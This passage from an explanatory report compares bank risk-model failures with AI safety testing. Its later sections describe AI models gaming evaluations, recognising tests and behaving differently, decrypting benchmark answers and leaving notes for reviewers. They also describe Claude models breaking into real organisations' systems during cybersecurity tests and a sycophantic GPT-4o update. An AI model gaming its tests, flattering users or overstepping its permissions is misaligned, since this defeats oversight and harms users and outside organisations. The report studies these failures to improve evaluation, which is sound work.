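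The totals UBS gave senior managers also left out positions the bank regarded as hedged, even when the hedge covered losses of only up to 2% to 4% of the position's value. On a $10 billion position, such a hedge pays at most $400 million.

#### Positions that changed the market

UBS held about $50 billion of the top layers, and the people responsible believed they could sell them at short notice. Outside investors had little interest in these layers because the returns were so low. The Commission found that, at least late in the boom, the CDO business worked only because UBS, Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and others were willing to keep the top layers. The banks expected to sell into a market that their own demand had been supporting. UBS also assumed it could sell its other AAA mortgage and consumer debt within a month, and it lost $1.99 billion on a reserve that it held to have cash available.

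Something similar probably happened to Goldman's fund. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo suggested that at least one large fund had to sell in a hurry. Other funds used similar strategies and held similar shares, so its sales pushed down those shares' prices and forced more selling. Each fund's past data came from a time when fewer people were trading on the same ideas.

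#### Choosing the model that gives the better answer

People at UBS had considered harsher assumptions in their simulations and discarded them as unrealistic. The Commission found no evidence that anyone did this in bad faith. The bank was trying to catch up with its competitors. Harsher assumptions would have restricted a profitable business, and anyone proposing them had to convince people who sincerely believed the business was safe.

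In January 2012, when JPMorgan Chase's investment office was exceeding its value-at-risk (VaR) limits, the bank adopted a new model that cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The office went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, according to a US Senate subcommittee. The bank found mistakes in the new model's spreadsheets and went back to the old model in May.

### The best of many backtests

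Selecting a favourable result is harmful even when every calculation is correct. Traders backtest a strategy by calculating what it would have earned in the past. With a computer, they can test thousands of variations and keep the best one. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), by Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu, shows how quickly this produces an impressive record for a worthless strategy.

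They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average yearly return above a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Investors usually think a ratio of 1 is good. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of 0, but its ratio in a backtest of *y* years will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. If a trader tries *N* independent worthless strategies, the best of them will on average score about

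[(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))] / √*y*

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. With two years of data, seven attempts are enough to expect a ratio of about 1. With five years, it takes 45. An investor who sees only the winning backtest cannot tell it from the record of a good strategy, and should expect it to earn nothing in future.

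An overfitted strategy can also lose money. If prices tend to return to their earlier levels, a strategy fitted to a past rise is likely to lose money when the rise reverses. Bailey and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports a backtest to disclose how many versions of the strategy they tried.

In a companion paper, the same four researchers proposed a way to estimate how likely a backtest is to be overfit. They divide the past into, say, 16 equal periods and choose eight, which can be done in 12,870 ways. For each choice, they pick the strategy that did best in those eight periods and see how it ranks in the other eight. If the winner falls in the bottom half about as often as in the top half, choosing it was no better than choosing at random. This method detects overfitting to accidents within the data, but if all 16 periods were calm, it can't show how a strategy would perform in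 a turbulent market.

AI developers have the same problem when they try many versions of a model. Suppose the payments company tries 45 configurations of its assistant, each of which fails on 2% of tasks, and runs 200 tests on each. There is a 55% chance that at least one configuration passes every test. The company could then apply the 3/*n* rule to that one and conclude, with apparent 95% confidence, that it fails on at most 1.5% of tasks. To get a valid figure, the company should choose a configuration first and then run new tests on it. If it changes the configuration every time the new tests go badly, those tests become part of the selection process and no longer give a valid figure.

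### Measures that include bad years

Regulators responded to the crisis by requiring banks to use data from bad times. In 2009 the Basel Committee introduced stressed VaR, which a bank calculates from a year of severe market trouble and adds to its ordinary VaR, so a long calm period can no longer reduce its capital requirement to very little. But the bad year must already have happened. In late 2020, UBS's market risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital for trading, rose by 11%, largely because the bank had added the Covid-19 period to its stress data, according to *UBS factors in Covid shock to stressed VAR, causing RWA surge*. The added data helps with a later shock like the pandemic, but the bank did not have it when the pandemic hit.

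The committee later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, this makes almost no difference, because expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and 99% VaR is 2.33. The change matters when a few losses are enormous. Suppose the worst 25 losses in 1,000 days are all about 10 million francs. If one of them becomes 500 million, VaR stays at about 10 million, but expected shortfall rises to nearly 30 million. However, expected shortfall cannot include a huge loss that is absent from the data. It is also harder to check than VaR because it depends on the size of a few extreme losses, and regulators still backtest by counting VaR exceptions.

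A further rule makes positions more expensive to hold when price data is missing, whereas under the old approach missing data could make them look safe. Banks may model a risk factor, such as the interest rate on a certain kind of bond, only if they have enough real prices for it. The standard is 100 prices in the past year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* adds principles for judging the data. If a factor fails, the bank must hold capital against a stress scenario for it, with less credit for the chance that gains on other positions will offset the loss.

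The rule measures how much data a bank has, but not whether the data cover the conditions that matter. Traders exchanged euros for francs constantly between 2011 and 2015, so the exchange rate would have passed easily, even though the thousands of prices all reflected the central bank's promise.

In a reverse stress test, which British regulators have required since 2010, a firm assumes that it has failed and works back to the events that could have caused the failure. This makes it harder to stop at a scenario that the firm survives comfortably. UBS might have started with a loss of $20 billion and looked for positions big enough to produce it, which would have led quickly to the $50 billion in CDOs. But someone still has to decide whether the scenario is plausible enough to act on, and UBS had already rejected milder scenarios.

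Many of these requirements have been slow to take effect. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the new market-risk rules by another year, to January 2027, partly because it was unclear when the United States would adopt its version. A month later, Britain's regulator proposed delaying the rules on banks' own models until 2028. Banks can therefore keep using measures for well over a decade after their regulators have judged them inadequate.

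### Tests set by supervisors

In a supervisory stress test, the authorities choose the scenario and estimate how much capital each bank would have left. The American test of 2009 is the strongest example in favor of the method. It covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, found that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion more capital, and required them to raise it. The government had promised to supply whatever they could not get from investors. Confidence in the banks recovered, at least partly because the shortfalls the test found had to be filled.

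An earlier American test had been much less useful. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that supported much of the mortgage market, passed their regulator's stress test until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator never updated the model behind the test while the test was in force, though the mortgage market had changed greatly. The test's house-price scenario was also too mild.

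#### Dexia

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published stress tests of 90 banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, had a capital ratio of 10.4% in the bad scenario, more than double the 5% pass mark. In October the French, Belgian and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it and break it up.

Dexia had financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and it held a lot of debt issued by Greece and other troubled governments. When lenders lost confidence, it could not renew its loans. The test measured whether losses would use up the bank's capital over two years, but not whether it would run out of cash in two weeks. The capital estimate could have been roughly right for the scenario without showing whether Dexia would survive the year.

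#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to technology companies, failed in March 2023 because interest rates had risen. It had put a large share of its deposits into long-term bonds when rates were low. When rates rise by one percentage point, the price of bonds like those falls by about 6%. By the end of 2022, the bank's unrealised losses on the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March.

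The main scenarios in the Federal Reserve's tests for 2021, 2022 and 2023 were all deep recessions with short-term rates at or near zero. They reasonably resembled 2008 or 2020, but those conditions would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. In February 2023 the Federal Reserve announced an additional scenario with higher inflation and rates, but it applied only to the trading positions of the largest banks.

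Silicon Valley Bank failed before taking any of these stress tests. It had grown enough to qualify, but the rules gave it time to prepare, and its first test would have been in 2024. Including it earlier would have achieved little without a change to the scenario as well.

Some of the bank's own models had produced warnings. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, when a measure of interest-rate risk went over its limit in 2022, the bank changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. This lowered the measure without reducing the risk.

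#### Publishing the test in advance

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models and scenarios for public comment before using them. In February 2026 it left banks' stress-based capital requirements unchanged until 2027 while it considered the responses. Supporters point out that the tests determine how many billions of dollars a bank must hold, and that outsiders can find errors only in models they can see. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that banks would adjust their businesses to suit the published test.

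The arguments for publishing a stress test in advance and for keeping it secret are both strong. Secrecy would not have improved the test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed, because its faults were an old model and a mild scenario, which public criticism might have exposed. But a bank that knows the scenario can buy assets whose losses the model underestimates, which improves its results more than its safety. Publishing the models but keeping some scenarios secret until the test would preserve much of the benefit of each approach.

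### How far the comparison with AI holds

The causes of failure in finance carry over fairly well to AI. An AI model's clean record depends on its users, permissions and supervisors, much as the franc's depended on a central bank's promise. Its safeguards can also fail together, as the hedges at UBS did. Widespread adoption can change the conditions too. If most companies use the same coding assistant, attackers have much more reason to study it, and a single weakness affects all of those companies.

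An AI developer can run the same model through millions of simulated tasks, whereas a bank cannot rerun 2007 with different positions. But banks can detect failures more easily, because they calculate trading losses every day and cannot overlook an exception for long. A developer may never learn that its model wrote a subtly insecure program. Banks also have records of financial crises going back centuries, while general-purpose AI models have been in wide use for only a few years.

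The largest difference is that banks hold capital in case their models are wrong, so regulators do not need to trust the models completely. Under the 1996 rules, a bank with a one-day VaR of 100 million francs would have a ten-day VaR of about 316 million if daily losses were independent. It would have to hold three times that, or roughly 950 million, which is more than nine times its one-day VaR. If the true VaR were twice the estimate, the bank's capital would still be almost five times the true one-day VaR.

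Even in finance, capital can fail to cover a model's errors. UBS held too little against its CDOs because the same mistaken ratings determined both the estimated risk and the capital, and in October 2008 it needed help from the Swiss government and central bank. A buffer set at three times a model's risk estimate protects against moderate errors, but it is still far too small when the model estimates almost no risk and the real risk is large.

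AI developers have some partial substitutes. The payments company could set money aside to compensate customers for its assistant's mistakes, and keep copies of old software so that it can reverse a bad change. Neither would help after a leak of confidential records, and no fund can make up for a large number of deaths. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if the damages would exceed everything it owns. He proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse, and that governments require developers to carry insurance.

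For harms that money cannot repair, a developer has to build the margin into what the model is allowed to do. Buhl and colleagues' sketch does this by leaving room for a year of improvements in prompting and software. The payments company could also adapt the rule on missing data. If it has seen its assistant complete only a dozen tasks of a certain kind, it could require an engineer's approval for every task of that kind, however well those dozen went. It could also fix in advance the number of faults at which the assistant would lose permission to release changes, as the Basel zones do for capital, so that nobody has to argue for stricter limits in the middle of a busy quarter. The company would lose some convenience when the limits were stricter than necessary, much as banks bear the expense of capital they turn out not to need.

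## Whether tests predict deployment when models can recognise them

Audits, red-team exercises and simulated scenarios support a safety case only if a model behaves under test roughly as it will in use. This assumption may fail if the model can tell from a conversation that it is being tested. It could then adjust its behaviour, as a bank can prepare for a stress test when it knows the scenario, but without needing advance notice. Someone who accepts the assumption can treat 10,000 clean tests as strong evidence, but others may give them almost no weight.

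A simple equation separates two parts of the disagreement. As before, *p* is the failure rate in tests and *q* is the rate in use. Suppose the model correctly takes a share *a* of tests to be tests, and mistakes a share *b* of real conversations for tests. It fails at rate *x* when it takes a situation to be real and at rate *y* when it takes it to be a test. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

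*q* − *p* = (*a* − *b*)(*x* − *y*)

Tests mislead badly only if the model can tell them from real use and behaves differently when it does. A developer can make tests more realistic, so that the model is less able to tell them from real use. The developer can also change whether the model believes it is being tested, to estimate how much that belief affects its behaviour.

Suppose the payments company's assistant recognises 99% of its 2,000 tests and passes every one it recognises. Then only 20 of the tests provide evidence about real work. If it passes those 20 as well, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in real work is about 14%, compared with 0.15% if all 2,000 had counted.

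### Three ways to measure recognition

Researchers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that the model may be in a test. They can also show a model finished transcripts and ask it to sort tests from real use, or use interpretability tools to look for signs in the model's internal activity that it recognises a test.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used the first two methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also measured "metagaming", meaning the model's reasoning about how people or programs will check its work.

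| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning states that it is a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The measures differ widely on the same tests. GPT-5.2 could identify every reward-hacking test when asked, but wrote that it was in a safety test in only about one in 80 of them. Classification shows what a model could work out, so it may overstate what the model considers unprompted, while stated suspicion may understate it because a model can act on something it never writes down. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

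Since early 2025, models have become more likely to say they suspect they are being tested, though the rise has been uneven. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the scoring program during a test. Forkast reported in July 2026 that Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, had later found rates of 43% in a preliminary version of GPT-5.5 and 16% in GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rate could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests or that it wrote about them less often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

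Training seems to encourage some of this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, argue that metagaming makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret. According to OpenAI, such reasoning grew during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code. The model did this even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

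For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checked the model's internal activity during its automated audit for signs that it recognised tests. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a second model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures reveal little about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In terms of the equation, they are evidence about *a* and evidence that *x* and *y* differ, but they don't give the sign or size of the difference.

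### What recognition does to behaviour

The usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn reported that suppressing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

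If a model with Fable 5.2's two rates recognised tests as reliably as GPT-5.2 can, it would cheat about 7% of the time in tests and about 33% of the time in real use. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also gives a second reason for caution, because Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws after seeming remarkably honest on most of a larger set of tempting tasks.

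Recognition can also spoil a test of ability. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Its score on those questions no longer measured its ability to search.

OpenAI has also found models doing worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six had lower success rates in tests than in similar real situations.

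Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false one lowered the rate. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work.

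This complicates the equation, because *y* depends on the purpose the model infers for the test. A developer therefore cannot assume that recognised tests always give unduly good results. An unduly bad result is less dangerous than an unduly good one, but it can still lead researchers to work on the wrong problem, and a later rise in the score may only mean that models have become better at predicting what testers want.

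### Making the tests more realistic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments is that models can recognise tests. It admits that many of its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were recognisably unrealistic, and describes several remedies.

Some tests use real material. Many of the automated audits gave the model the instructions and tools that Anthropic's staff commonly use with its coding product. Others followed short descriptions of real high-stakes work inside the company, or let the auditing agent draw on internal documents and transcripts. If the auditing agent wrote an unrealistic message, a filter rejected it and made the agent try again. Anthropic also built a small trap from a real research project.

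Another remedy is to look for patterns in the model's internal activity associated with the idea of being in a test, then suppress them while the model runs. Anthropic ran most of its important tests both with and without this suppression. If a model misbehaves much more with suppression, the ordinary tests probably understated how much it misbehaves. If nothing changes, either recognising the test has little effect or the researchers suppressed the wrong pattern, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

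Anthropic also relied heavily on observations from training and early internal use, and for the first time it analysed conversations from a trial with outside customers who had agreed to share them. The trial showed moderate differences between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, but no significant unexpected problem. This evidence mostly avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because the work is real. But it covers only how people used the model during the trial, and they may have been watching it more closely than later users will.

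These measures do not produce a forecast that Anthropic could check after release, so it is hard to say how much they improved its predictions. Some gaps seem to have remained, because a business simulation that Anthropic had not designed to test alignment revealed mildly concerning behaviour that it would not have expected from its main assessment.

#### METR's objection

In its March 2026 review, METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of this assessment. It thought that recognition of tests might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Other, similar behaviour might therefore have gone unnoticed. In 2025 METR had already argued that Claude Opus 4 could reason in misaligned ways without showing it in its written reasoning. If so, a model could also recognise a test without writing that it had.

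Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about being trained or tested roughly as often as Opus 4.5 did. This had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to go along with harmful requests. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests was not hiding important problems, citing its improved tests, its interpretability work and the model's behaviour in real use.

Anthropic also has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims only that a model cannot carry out long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. That is a good reply to the worry that Opus 4.6 might secretly work out an elaborate plan, but a weaker reply to METR's objection, because a model can notice that a question looks like an exam, and behave a little more carefully as a result, without a long chain of reasoning.

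METR recommended deeper investigation of how models recognise tests and of hidden misaligned reasoning. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it was more confident because people had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its review of automated research also relied partly on experience gained after release.

### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI makes its test material almost identical to real use. Williams and colleagues take a sample of people's conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share showing each kind serves as a forecast of how often it will occur after release. The researchers then run the same checks on real conversations with the released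 model and compare the results.

GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests at nearly the same rate as real ones (5.1% against 5.4%). A model that misbehaved only when it took a conversation to be real would have about one opportunity to reveal this in 10,000 traditional scheming tests, but about 9,500 in 10,000 simulated conversations.

The forecasts have been fairly good. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they made their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across the releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Using a standard set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed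 on them, gave the right direction in seven.

A much cruder forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, was about as accurate overall as the simulation because many of the rates hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate mainly where rates changed substantially, with a smaller error in eight of those 11 cases. Predicting such changes matters most for a safety case, but the cruder forecast's overall accuracy also supports the continuity argument for ordinary upgrades.

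The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations, so that any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what people asked. The simulation caused most of the large errors. If it had reproduced the real software perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

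Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tools, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time and examples of past tool responses. A judge model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones in roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. It mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

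Very rare disasters are still a problem, since any sample of ordinary use can miss them. Grading can also fail, because checks for deception often depend on the model's written reasoning.

Production-based tests deal well with recognition but only partly with new conditions, because a simulation made from last month's conversations reflects last month's use. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do, such as new tools or wider permissions. The payments company could replay its past coding requests to a new assistant and learn a good deal about how it would handle similar ones, but much less about what it would do once it could release changes on its own, because that choice was not available in any of the old sessions.

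OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists these simulations alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and treats recognition as a question about the fixed tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research organisation's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Researchers without such access can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

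### Simulations that were connected to the internet

In 2026 a mistake produced something close to a natural experiment. Several Claude models took cybersecurity tests whose instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open and the models entered real organisations' systems.

Anthropic found the first cases in July, when it searched its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests involved, which gave the model a fictional target and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of information without stating which systems were off limits. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had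 not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic discovered in August that this search had missed a fourth incident, and then widened it to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

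| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered outside organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 real systems ran, while writing that it was in a simulation |
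| Internal research model | 1 | Entered an unrelated organisation's systems, then concluded that they were real and stopped |

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing. A configuration mistake cannot explain this case, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

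#### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had false information about their surroundings and repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that those surroundings were simulated. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later decided that it wasn't there.

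By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness. They tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude wrote.

The best evidence came from rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 had no task to finish and saw the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context. They were much more likely to judge, correctly, that the outputs came from a real system.

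Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model had seemed the best behaved of the three, but it continued the attack on most reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

#### What the incidents reveal about the tests

Here, models took reality to be a test, or at least wrote that it was one, and behaved badly. Researchers usually worry about a different problem, that a model will recognise a test and behave well because of it. A model that treats harmful actions as acceptable in a simulation is safe only as long as it never mistakes the real world for one. Making tests more realistic does not remove this danger, and may even make the mistake easier, because a model that has met many convincing simulations has some reason to think that the next convincing system is also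 a simulation.

The incidents also exposed gaps in pre-release audits and in monitoring. Anthropic says its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits. When Anthropic later ran newer monitors on the transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it, too, to classify the environment as simulated.

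The incidents provide much weaker evidence about how often models misbehave. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched were harmful, or about one in 23,500, but many of the 141,006 may never have had a working connection, so the rate among runs that did could be far higher. The figure is also a poor guide to ordinary work, because each model was told to break into something and lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that protect released models. The experiment is a poor comparison between models because each faced a different exercise.

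The incidents also did not reveal a model that had been pretending to be safe. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies and no goal beyond the assigned task. These findings are some evidence against pervasive misalignment, but they fit context-dependent misalignment well, since the incidents occurred in an unusual combination of circumstances that nobody had thought to test.

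Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each test, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and monitor it live. Testers should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment that could be false. These changes would probably have prevented the four incidents, but they do not show whether newer models would behave better if a similar mistake happened again.

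Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The result therefore doesn't show whether they would stop on a real system or call any system simulated in order to continue. A test on the live internet could show this, but it would put real systems at risk again.

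## Whether results carry over to new groups of users

A simulation built from last month's conversations covers only the people who used the model that month. Suppose the payments company wants to let small shopkeepers use its coding assistant to change their own checkout pages. The assistant's record comes from 200 professional engineers. Shopkeepers will ask for different things, describe them less precisely, and be less likely to spot a bad answer. The record can help predict how the assistant will do with shopkeepers only if some of the engineers resembled them in the ways that affect failures.

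### Reweighting the old record

If only the mix of users has changed, statisticians can correct for it by giving each old case the weight

*w* = (share of that kind of user in the new population) / (share in the old population)

Suppose 10% of the company's sessions came from trainees, and the assistant failed in 1% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall failure rate was 0.19%. If beginners like the trainees will make up 60% of future use, counting each trainee session six times and every other session 0.44 times raises the predicted failure rate to 0.64%.

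This works under an assumption called covariate shift, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) attributes to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The mix of cases may change, but each kind of case must have the same chance of failure as before. The method also requires every kind of user in the new group to appear in the old data, a condition that *Stratified Learning* (2021) includes in its account. If shopkeepers never appeared, calculating their weight means dividing by zero. If they then make up 1% of users, the old record can't rule out that the assistant fails every one of them, which would add a percentage point to the overall failure rate.

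Groups that appear only rarely are nearly as troublesome. Suppose a developer has a million clean sessions, 0.1% of them from one group. The 3/*n* rule gives an overall bound of three failures in a million, but the group's bound is only three in 1,000 because it accounts for just 1,000 sessions. If the group becomes half of all use, the failures that the record cannot rule out could all fall within it, so the overall bound becomes half of three in 1,000, or 1.5 in 1,000. That is 500 times weaker, and about the same bound that 2,000 clean sessions drawn from the new mix would give. To get the old bound back, the developer would need about 500,000 clean sessions from the group.

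Each session from the group now has a weight of 500, so a single failure among them would change the estimate enormously. Shimodaira proposed steadying such estimates by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weight of 500 falls to about 22. But the group then supplies only about 3% of the weighted evidence despite making up half of the users, so this adjustment is poorly suited to a safety case.

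Much of the research on reweighting also assumes that the weights either stay below some limit or are known exactly, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out. A developer about to open a free service to the public can't rely on either assumption.

### Which differences matter

Deciding how to divide people into groups is harder than the arithmetic. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when researchers may apply the results of an experiment in one population to another, which they call transportability. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can reweight by age:

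effect in New York = Σ (effect in Los Angeles at age *z*) × (share of New Yorkers aged *z*)

Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't influence the treatment or its effect, but they tend to go with age. The researchers find that New Yorkers' skills differ from those of people in Los Angeles. New Yorkers may be the same age but learn earlier, in which case the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment, or they may be older, in which case it needs adjustment. The data fit both explanations equally well because nobody recorded age. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

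The payments company could make this mistake by reweighting on request length. Among its own staff, perhaps 90% of short requests come from experienced engineers who know exactly what they want. With the failure rates above, short requests from staff fail 0.19% of the time. Among the new customers, 90% of short requests might come from beginners who don't know what else to mention, so short requests would fail 0.91% of the time. Both groups send plenty of short requests, so the company would see no gap in its data, and its forecast for the new customers' short requests would be too low by a factor of nearly five.

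Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram of what causes the outcome and marking each cause that might work differently in the new population. Researchers who leave a cause unmarked are assuming it works the same way in both populations. If they mark every cause, they can't carry any results over. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. That criticism is useful for a safety case. The payments company might assume that its assistant writes equally safe code for the same job however the customer words the request. It could check this before release by having shopkeepers describe 200 jobs that its engineers have already given the assistant.

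### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

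OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers before release, were generally positive, including those on behaviour. In A/B tests, which compared the new version with the old one among a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

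The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI initially thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

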